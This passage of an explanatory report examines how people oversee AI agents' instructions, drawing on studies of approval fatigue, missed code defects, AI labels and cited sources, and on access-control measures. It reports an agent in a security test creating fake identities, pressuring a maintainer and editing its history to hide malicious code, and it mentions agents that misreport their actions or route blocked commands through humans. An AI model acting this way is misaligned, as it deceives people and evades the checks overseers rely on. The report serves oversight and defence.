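The competing activity can also be the person's own thoughts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 online displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. The 10% group missed a larger share of its targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of this difference.

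That result is hard to explain mainly by a change in criterion, but the study's design may have favoured mind wandering as an explanation. Dewis and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their answers, so that they would not connect their errors with their daydreaming. If feedback drives much of the change in criterion, attention would explain more of what remained without it. The researchers also relied on participants' reports of their own thoughts and could not assign anyone to daydream.

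Both explanations are plausible for office work. One employee reads the agent's instruction, has a slight doubt, and decides the agent is probably right. Another pastes the command while thinking about a meeting and never questions it.

### What programmers missed in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested oversight of an AI agent more directly. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Another noticed their own lapse only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

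The main experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, with at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three, using an agent that wrote code straight into their file. Participants had to pass automatic checks before handing in their work, and the researchers explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. In every round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and triggered a comment exposing the problem.

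In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance was zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it.

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They handed in faulty code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was almost as high for missed defects (4.12) as for resolved ones (4.30).

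Few participants had simply skipped the checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Usable result | 71 |
| Did more than the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two further defects without going through all of these stages. Most of the drop from 65 to 40 came from generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. An employee who replies "Are you sure?" to a forum answer is doing much the same thing. The effort may reassure them, but they haven't looked at anything the agent might have got wrong.

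Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

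Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing checks by the same person, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones.

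After the first round, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions. The resolution rate then rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were more likely to recognise a defect. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Employees seldom get such feedback after following an agent's instructions, so the first-round rate is probably closer to that of ordinary work.

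The most direct evidence on whether checking declines is also the least certain. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). If one correct task can undo the effect of a visible failure, checking declines very quickly. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and resolving two more defects would have raised the rate to 27%. Participants also did about equally well overall on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the evidence only suggestive.

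The experiment also didn't test an agent that is usually right. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants had far more reason for suspicion than users of a good agent have, yet they still missed most of the silent defects. However, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if it had mattered. Resolution rates also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of tasks could easily have produced an overall figure well above or below 39%.

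Another difference from agent-written instructions is that the coding agent changed the file itself, whereas an employee who follows a forum answer has to carry out each step. The experiment can't show whether doing the work by hand gives the employee another chance to notice the problem or just keeps them busy.

### Approval fatigue

Checking can also decline because people have to do so much of it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from approving many requests in a row. The best field figures come from coding agents, because their developers can count the requests. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for permission before every file change and every command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode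 is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures in the same way, so they may not show an increase.

An approval rate of 97% does not in itself show that people have stopped paying attention. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. They may, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a routine request such as listing the files in a folder.

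A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

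The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster to click from the start. Even early on, when testers had approved relatively few requests, about five in six approved the dangerous command, so although fatigue can explain the decline, something else must explain most of the failures.

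The testers may not have cared enough, since they worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Some may not have understood the command. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable, but the testers may not have known enough to detect it. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify replacing permission requests with this classifier, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

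Tired reviewers can also turn off requests for their approval, and then even an obvious error might go unseen. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

An employee working through an agent's ticket of 20 numbered commands may check each one less carefully as they go, much as people do when they click an approval button repeatedly. After watching 14 commands work, they may read the fifteenth just closely enough to copy it.

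### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

A person could reverse the decline described so far by paying attention again. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities people need to supervise them, including critical judgement and knowledge of the work itself.

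The argument builds on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. When designers automate most of a job, they leave operators with the parts that could not be automated, such as taking over when the system fails. Operators then spend their time on tiring monitoring instead of the routine work that kept up the skills they need to take over. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than before, because their interventions are rare but crucial.

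Something similar could happen with written instructions. A database administrator who used to work out permission changes from scratch, and now carries out the agent's version, gets less practice at recognizing a correct change. A newcomer who has only ever followed the agent's version may never learn to recognize one. Mitchell and colleagues also raise this second possibility, which may be more serious because the newcomer has no earlier skill to recover.

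Mitchell and colleagues also reason that tired reviewers could make the agents worse through a potential feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If a developer counts an approval as a sign of good work, and reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries over ones that expose a problem. Later reviewers would then have even less information to help them find mistakes.

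Mitchell and colleagues' position paper has no experiment of its own. It cites studies that report skill loss, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance after sustained use of AI. In one of the more specific studies, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. The study measured brain activity while people were using the tool. Lower activity is unsurprising when a tool does part of the work, and it doesn't establish that the writers became worse at writing without it.

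They also cite users' own reports. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI generated everything. Such reports are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak measurements, given how poorly the programmers in the same research project judged their own success.

The coding experiment gives the claim some indirect support. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern suggests that anyone who lost programming skill would become worse at catching an agent's errors. The experiment doesn't show that using agents causes people to lose skill. Participants with more experience of agents did no better or worse than the others, which might mean that heavy use had done no damage,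 or that the heavy users had started with more skill and lost some of it. Participants became better at oversight during the session, although they had the benefit of seeing their results.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and that the effects measured so far are modest and temporary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise and keep track of. That is a good reply for agents that act, but it is much less convincing for an agent that answers a question in a forum, because the employee reads the answer and decides what to do with it, as they would with a search result. The remaining difference is that a search usually returns several pages that may disagree, while the agent returns one answer.

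The claim is therefore well supported for attention during a working session, but its prediction about skill is still uncertain. To test that prediction, researchers would have to measure what employees can do unaided, randomly assign some of them to work with an agent for several months, and then measure everyone unaided again.

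## Checking the source of an instruction

An employee who lacks the skill to judge an agent's instruction can still check its source. They can find out which agent wrote it and look up that agent's record, ask the person who requested it whether they read it and what they checked, and compare it with the documents it relies on. Forum posts and tickets often leave out the agent, the requester or the documents.

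### How the source gets lost

Suppose an engineer asks an agent how to let the finance team see a report. The agent finds a company wiki page and answers with a list of steps and a link. The engineer copies the steps, but not the link, into a ticket for the database administrator. A second agent shortens the ticket to "Grant the finance group read access to the billing tables" and puts it in the administrator's queue.

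The administrator sees one line under the engineer's name, with no mention of the agents or the wiki page. The ticket looks the same whether the engineer tested the steps or pasted them unread. Nobody meant to hide anything, since shortening a ticket normally makes it easier to use.

A forum post is more likely to keep the agent's name, as the footer at Meta did, but it may not show who ran the agent or whether anyone read the answer before it was posted. Even the name may not reveal much, because "Database Support" could search different documents or run on a different model than it did last month.

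Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random, so they were responding to more than the presence of a link. However, trust ratings don't show whether anyone opened the links.

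### What an AI label changes

The simplest remedy is to label the text as AI-written. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were not told who wrote it.

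The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points), and the gap of about one point between the AI and human labels could easily have been chance. Nearly 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The AI label could still have made the messages up to about three points less persuasive than the human label did. The AI label also called the model an expert, which may have offset some suspicion.

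*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found much the same in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably made little difference because 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, realised that they were talking to a chatbot.

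That can't fully explain the earlier result. Among Gallegos and colleagues' participants who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Many readers would therefore have learned from the label that an AI wrote the message, yet the label did not make it less persuasive. People apparently don't treat AI authorship as a reason to doubt what they read.

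Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion, and an order to conceal its goal. This cut the change in support by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. The result suggests that who asked for a text, and why, matters more to readers than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

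Office agents respond to requests that the reader may never see, though most have no secret aim to disclose. The administrator might treat the line about billing tables differently after learning that the engineer had asked for the fastest way to get a report out by noon. This is an extrapolation, because participants in the experiment learned of the aim, the method and the concealment together, and the concealment alone may have put them off. The disclosure made them harder to persuade, but the task had no right answer, so they may have rejected good arguments along with bad ones.

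Stronger warnings can fail too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to side with them. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered participants' trust in it and made it seem less objective. But participants who saw this warning were about as sure as the others that they had been right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

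Flattery may be harder to discount than a technical instruction because people want to believe it. Even so, if a company tested a new label by surveying its staff, it might find that they trusted the agent less and conclude that the label worked, while they kept following the agent's instructions as before.

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. In a small experiment on short fiction, Todasco and Cesare (*Know Your Author*, 2026) found no reliable overall effect of an AI label, but people with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to recommend stories that carried one. Gallegos and colleagues found that older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. If employees vary in the same way, a label could make an agent's keenest users less careful and other employees more careful.

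### When people discount a machine's advice

Some people reject advice because a machine gave it, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. It can occur even when the algorithm clearly outperforms humans, and it seems to be strongest after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake. In other experiments, though, people relied more on an algorithm than on a person.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed findings on how people respond to AI-written arguments and advice. In one experiment, participants found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI than when they were labeled as coming from a human. In another, participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In a third, participants who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source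 as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. As with Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings, the disclosure changed people's opinion of the source more than their intentions.

The clearest evidence of aversion to instructions comes from four online experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, in which a human or an AI supervisor gave an openly unfair order. In the first, 491 participants played a human resources officer who had to recommend a salary cut of up to $5,000 for an employee. After they had proposed a figure, their supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151 because the employee was a single parent and would probably miss more work. The supervisor was either a senior colleague called Alex Davie or a computer program called CompNet, and in both cases it controlled the participant's performance reviews and promotion. Participants then gave a final figure.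 The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the order:

adherence = (final cut − first cut) / (ordered cut − first cut)

A score of 0 means the person did not change their proposal, and 1 means they fully complied. The average score was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. Someone who first proposed a $1,000 cut would end up at about $1,980 with the human and $1,760 with the AI.

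In the fourth experiment, 320 participants believed they were recommending a bonus for a real partner, and the supervisor told them to make it very low because the partner was a single parent. Adherence averaged 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI. In both experiments, participants followed the AI's instructions to some degree, but about a quarter less than the human's.

Participants may have been reacting to a supervisor who seemed unfit to judge a moral question, rather than to a machine. In another of the experiments, they followed the AI about as much as a human supervisor who was described as having little empathy or foresight (0.27 for the AI and 0.26 for the human). But giving the AI a human-like voice and claiming that it could feel emotions did not increase adherence.

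These orders were also unusually easy to recognise as wrong because the supervisor stated the discriminatory reason plainly. The experiments therefore suggest that people resist a machine more when they can see what is wrong with its instruction. This is of little help when they can't see the problem, as with a database command that exposes customer records but may look like any other command.

A different form of resistance has appeared at OpenAI, where many employees connect ChatGPT to Slack. In an August 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, reported that people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even when they would happily do the same work if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression. Brockman took it as a sign of how much people value helping each other. Another possible reason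 is that a request from an agent suggests the coworker spent no time on it. People who dislike a request can still carry it out without checking it.

These findings are consistent with each other if people's reactions depend on what the text asks of them. An answer to an employee's own question saves them work, and they are probably poorly placed to judge it because they had to ask. Both are reasons to defer to the answer, and employees have more reason to defer if it is polished and takes a long time to verify. A request for help takes up the recipient's time and mostly benefits somebody else, which gives them a reason to look for faults. They are also more likely to object if they have recently seen the agent fail, or if they can see that the instruction is wrong without any expertise.

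Readers might welcome agent-written steps in a forum but distrust the same steps in a ticket queue. Distrusting everything an agent writes doesn't replace checking, because a reader can still accept a bad agent-written instruction that a colleague has pasted under their own name.

### Showing the documents

Showing the documents behind an answer gives readers a way to tell whether it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and for half the questions its answer came with three clickable sources.

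When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted 78.2% of its wrong answers. Adding sources reduced this to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not more suspicious in general, which would have lowered both figures. Their overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 52.6%.

The gain is likely to be smaller for an agent's posts, because agents usually explain their answers. When Theta's answers came with an explanation, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. If an agent gave 50 wrong instructions a month and employees behaved like these participants, they would carry out about 38 of them instead of 41. The participants answered trivia questions that the researchers chose because most people got them wrong, so office figures could be quite different.

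Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Overall, participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. In the researchers' preliminary study, 16 people who thought aloud while working with ChatGPT opened sources much more often (63.8%), possibly because somebody was watching.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source often still submitted the wrong answer. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for participants who had sources but opened none, and they may simply have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but the researchers had chosen three links at random from those an AI search engine returned, so the deciding fact may have been hard to find or missing. Readers face the same problem when an agent links to a 40-page manual.

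Adding sources also raised participants' confidence when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%. In a forum, a follow-up question might prompt a colleague to notice the mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested answers that readers could correct by checking the sources. At Amazon, the wrong advice came from an outdated wiki, so a link to the source would have led to a page that supported it.

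### Keeping the source attached

A company could require each agent-written post to have a named human sponsor who has read it. If no one has read the post, it should state this, which the footer at Meta did not do.

A sponsor's name could also make a wrong instruction more convincing than the agent's name would, even if the sponsor clicked "approve" without reading it. Participants in the supervisor experiments went further in following unfair orders when the orders came from a human. A note of what the sponsor did, such as "ran this on a test copy" or "read it but did not test it", would help the reader judge how much to trust the sponsor's approval. The sponsor could also include the original request, which is the closest office equivalent to the disclosure that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study.

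Of these practices, linking to sources has the most direct experimental support, although Kim and colleagues tested links to whole web pages. People rarely click the links, which suggests that the post itself should show the relevant passage, its date and the name of the person responsible for the page. The date should be when somebody last confirmed the content, since fixing a typo can make an old page look new. Readers who can't judge the passage can ask the person named.

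Having the document retrieval software attach these details would be safer than having the agent write them. Language models sometimes invent sources or cite real ones that do not support the statement, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior. A retrieval record avoids invented sources, but it proves only that the agent opened the page, not that the page supports the instruction.

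A warning on stale documents would address the Amazon problem more directly. A change to the system since somebody last confirmed the page would be a better trigger than the page's age, because a three-year-old page about expense claims may still be correct, while a page from last week may describe a system that a team replaced yesterday. The wording probably matters too. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a general warning did not change what people intended to do. A warning such as "this page describes the permissions system we replaced in June" would give the reader a specific reason to stop, but the experiment did not compare general and specific warnings, so a company would have to test this itself.

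The last practice is to confirm an instruction through a second channel, for example by phoning the sponsor instead of replying in the thread. This takes the most work of the four, so it makes sense mainly for changes that could do serious harm. It is also the only one that still works when the information in the thread is false.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows why checking the source of an instruction matters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched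 off the developer's safety filters against cyberattacks, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The fake identities could have looked like independent support for the change to anyone reading the discussion. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless, so the thread's history was also unreliable. A call to a known person would have avoided these problems. The maintainer also had an advantage that most employees lack, because deciding whether to accept strangers' code is part of the job. Someone reading an answer in their own company's forum doesn't have that role and may assume that everybody there is a colleague.

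If the agent is honest but mistaken, the second channel has to lead to a different source of evidence, such as the team that runs the system or the live system itself. Another agent that searches the same wiki would probably give the same outdated advice, and the employee might take the agreement as confirmation.

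## Checking the scope of an instruction

Employees have to check an instruction's scope as well as its source. An instruction can come from a known agent, respond to a colleague's genuine request and draw on an up-to-date document, yet still change far more than it needs to. Checking scope is especially important when the employee has permission to change things that the agent can't.

### How advice gets around access controls

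Suppose a company lets an agent read technical documentation but not change who can read a database. If the agent tries to widen a group's access, the database rejects the command. The agent may then put the same command in a ticket for a database administrator, who has permission to make the change. When the administrator runs it, the database accepts it. The access controls work as designed both times, because they check the permissions of whoever runs a command, regardless of who wrote it.

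The audit log has the same gap. It correctly records that the administrator ran a command at 14:02. But the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that the employee's decision looks like an ordinary human action in such logs. Companies rarely link the decision to the AI's recommendation, if they keep the recommendation at all. Investigators may then blame the administrator for a mistake that began with the agent. They also can't easily find other employees who followed the same advice, and the agent may keep giving it.

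OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, calls this problem "human-agent trust exploitation" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, gives the example of an AI assistant that tells a finance employee a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A false entry in the assistant's memory has corrupted the verification, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them*, a blog post by Auth0, which sells access-control software, repeats OWASP's description of the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" on the person who performs the final, audited action.

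The category describes the mechanism well, but its launch announcement gives little evidence of how often it happens. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) call the ten dangers "not theoretical risks" and give an example for six of them, but not for this one.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is mainly about attackers, but nobody has reported an attacker in the Meta or Amazon incidents. It recommends filtering out manipulated responses and limiting an agent's ability to post links, to stop attackers from manipulating people through agents. A filter that looks for manipulation may miss a mistake that no attacker caused.

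### The confused deputy

Security researchers have long studied a similar problem in programs. A confused deputy is a program that has rights its user lacks and misuses them on the user's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler was also allowed to write to its own directory, where the company kept its billing records. A user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, although the user had no right to write to that file.

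Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) quote Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", namely the user and its licence to write to its own directory. The slides also reject some obvious repairs. Having the compiler refuse to write to that directory could block a user who has a good reason to save something there, and having it refuse to overwrite the billing file would not protect any other sensitive files.

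OWASP applies the term to agents that have more rights than the people using them. An attacker might trick such an agent into running a database query that the attacker couldn't run directly. OWASP recommends limiting the agent's rights and checking whether the person making the request has permission for the action.

An employee who acts on an agent's instruction is in the same position as the compiler in "The Confused Deputy", using their own access rights on behalf of a requester. The database receives only the employee's identity, so it can't check whether the requester has the right to take the action. The employee can check this and, unlike the compiler, can also ask why the requester needs the change.

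The comparison is limited because tickets exist so that people without certain access rights can ask those who have them to make changes. The requester's lack of access therefore doesn't make the request wrong, but it does mean that somebody with authority over the data should have agreed to the change, and the employee should find out who that was.

### An instruction to widen read access

The ticket from the earlier example, "Grant the finance group read access to the billing tables", can pass every test of correctness. Suppose that the report runs one query, which adds up invoices by month, and that it fails for one analyst with the message "permission denied". The agent suggests this command:

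`GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA billing TO finance;`

The instruction lets every account in the finance group read every table in the billing section of the database. The administrator runs it, the report appears, and the engineer closes the ticket. The administrator should have checked five things before running it.

| What to establish | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Which systems and data the command touches | 14 billing tables, one of which holds customers' bank details. The query needs only the invoice table. |
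| Who gains access | 60 accounts, including 12 contractors and a reporting program. They could already read two of the tables, but not the invoices or bank details. |
| Whose approval it needs | The manager responsible for billing data, whom nobody has asked. |
| How to undo it | One command removes the access, but nothing recalls copies that people or programs have made. |
| Whether a narrower change would do | Yes. One analyst needs monthly totals for one day. |

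The command gives each of 60 accounts access to 12 more tables, which makes 720 new combinations of account and table when one would be enough. This count is a crude measure, because access to postcodes matters less than access to bank details, but it shows how much more access a short command can grant than the task requires.

The change is hard to undo. If the administrator reverses the command for all 14 tables, the finance group also loses access to the two it could read before, so the administrator has to record the existing permissions before making the change. Even then, if the reporting program copies everything it can read into a shared folder every night, removing the group's access the next morning would no longer protect the bank details.

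The narrower change is to create a view, a saved query that people can read like a table. This one would contain only the month and the invoice total, and the administrator would let only the analyst read it. The agent's command and the view both make the report work, so testing the report can't show which is better.

The administrator can look up the group's members and the tables in a few minutes, but the manager responsible for the data decides whether contractors may see bank details. An agent could draft answers to all five questions, but the administrator should still take the membership list from the live system, because an agent that relies on a wiki may list last year's members.

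### Controls that need less vigilance

An administrator with a long queue may have little attention left for the five questions, but companies can build some of the protection into their systems. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents, which CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced. According to TinyFish, an AI company, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan accordingly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That priority makes just as much sense when an employee carries out the agent's suggestion.

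The controls below are mostly professional recommendations. Auth0 and Zeltser offer theirs without measurements, but some of the experiments described earlier provide indirect evidence.

A preview shows the effects of a command before anyone runs it. For the billing ticket, it might read "60 accounts will gain access to 12 tables, including customer bank details", so the administrator doesn't have to look this up. Auth0 similarly recommends that an agent asking for approval to buy something name the product and quantity rather than make a general request to approve an action. A preview covers only the effects that the software can calculate, so it would probably leave out the nightly copy. Somebody also has to read it, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command whose text was in front of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a plain description of the consequences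 would have stopped more of them.

In a dry run, the administrator tries the command on a copy of the system, or in a mode that makes no lasting changes. This catches commands that fail, name the wrong group or alter an unexpected number of records. For the billing ticket, a dry run could be falsely reassuring, because the command works. The administrator would learn more by logging in to the copy as a contractor and trying to open the bank details. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who resolved a silent defect had made a targeted check like this.

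An automatic policy check blocks any change that breaks a written rule, even if the administrator is too tired to notice the problem. The rule "no contractor may read customer bank details" would stop the billing command. OWASP recommends rules that flag AI-generated code with elevated privileges for human review, but the software can't detect AI advice in a command that an administrator has typed, so the rule has to apply to the change itself. It should also examine the resulting permissions, because two tickets that look harmless separately can together expose data. One might add contractors to the finance group, and the next might give that group access to billing data.

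Like any list of sensitive files, policy checks only cover what someone has identified as sensitive, so a rule about bank details can't protect a table that nobody has labelled as containing them. Software that judges each command may cover some of these gaps. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. Those commands were clearly dangerous, but the danger in the billing command depends on who belongs to the group and what the tables contain.

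For permission changes and data exports, a company can also require a second authorisation. Zeltser compares this to the dual approval that organisations already require for wire transfers, and adds that the agent must not be able to bypass it. In the billing example, the manager responsible for the data would have to agree. This catches a change that only the administrator has misjudged. It misses one that both people misjudge, which is more likely if they both rely on the agent's summary. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* suggests that a change to a supplier's bank details might need a separate verification process outside the agent's control. (How much a second reviewer adds in practice is a separate question.)

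A staged rollout applies a change to a few people or machines first, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. It suits failures that people notice, such as a shopping app that stops working. An exposure of data often produces no error message and no complaint, so the first stage looks successful and the administrator continues. Staging would still help with the billing ticket, because an administrator who started with the one analyst would find that the report works and the other 59 accounts need no access.

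Time-limited permissions end unless somebody renews them. Auth0 describes a version in which an agent starts each task with no permissions, receives only those the task needs, and loses them when it finishes. A company can apply the same principle to the access that employees receive through tickets, and to an administrator's right to grant it. If the finance group's new access ended at 18:00, the nightly program would have no bank details to copy. An expiry time removes forgotten access, but it does not prevent harm that occurs before then. The exposure at Meta lasted about two hours, so a limit of one working day might have made no difference.

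Even with these controls, investigators may not learn why somebody made a change. A company could link the advice to the action by requiring a ticket number with every permission change. It would also have to keep the ticket's original text, the agent's name and version, and the documents the agent retrieved. If the advice turned out to be wrong, somebody could then find every change that cited it and decide which to reverse.

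OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs of agents' actions, which make tampering detectable, but a signature doesn't connect an agent's message to what a person did afterwards. That connection is also missing when an employee gets advice in a private chat and enters an unrelated ticket number. Even a complete record shows that the employee had the advice but not whether they relied on it.

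### Whether the extra steps do more harm than good

These controls slow people down, and people may start to dismiss a control that interrupts every task. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, told ITPro that employees who face a long queue with little explanation will "just click through". The signs of approval fatigue in Anthropic's experiment give this objection some support.

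The objection is strongest against requiring confirmation for every instruction. In the earlier example of a company whose agents give 1,000 instructions a month, spending two minutes to confirm each one would take about 33 hours a month. If 40 of those instructions change permissions or export data, confirming only those, at ten minutes each, would take less than seven hours, and employees would see confirmation requests much less often. OWASP similarly advises companies to automate low-risk decisions and save human attention for high-risk ones. However, a harmful instruction outside those categories, such as one that deletes old backups, would get no extra check.

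Reducing the number of requests would not be enough, because most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Expiry times and policy checks avoid part of the problem because they require no action from the employee when a change is acceptable. They can still cause trouble if badly set up. A rule that keeps blocking harmless changes will lead employees to ask for exemptions, which may remain after they are no longer needed.

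Companies also need a way to tell whether a confirmation step is working. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make told ITPro that if people approve 99% of an AI's proposals, the step is probably a rubber stamp. As with Claude Code's approval rate, though, the figure alone doesn't show how carefully people are checking. For permission changes, counting how often the step leads to a narrower change would be more informative.

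Extra steps can lead administrators to grant broader access. If creating a one-day view takes a form and a two-day wait, while opening the tables to the whole group takes one command, a busy administrator has good reason to choose the group, which may also prevent another request. The company can reverse this incentive by making the narrow change faster and requiring a second authorisation only for wider or longer access. For example, it could provide a template that gives one person access to non-sensitive data for one day.

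## Second reviewers, accountability and legal duties

The most common remedy for bad advice is to have another person review it, and requiring a second authorisation for permission changes is one version of this. In Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry, a fellow at the business school's Accountable AI Lab, draws this lesson from the Amazon outages and tells companies to require senior review of AI-suggested changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether they check for themselves or rely on the first.

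### What two reviewers should catch

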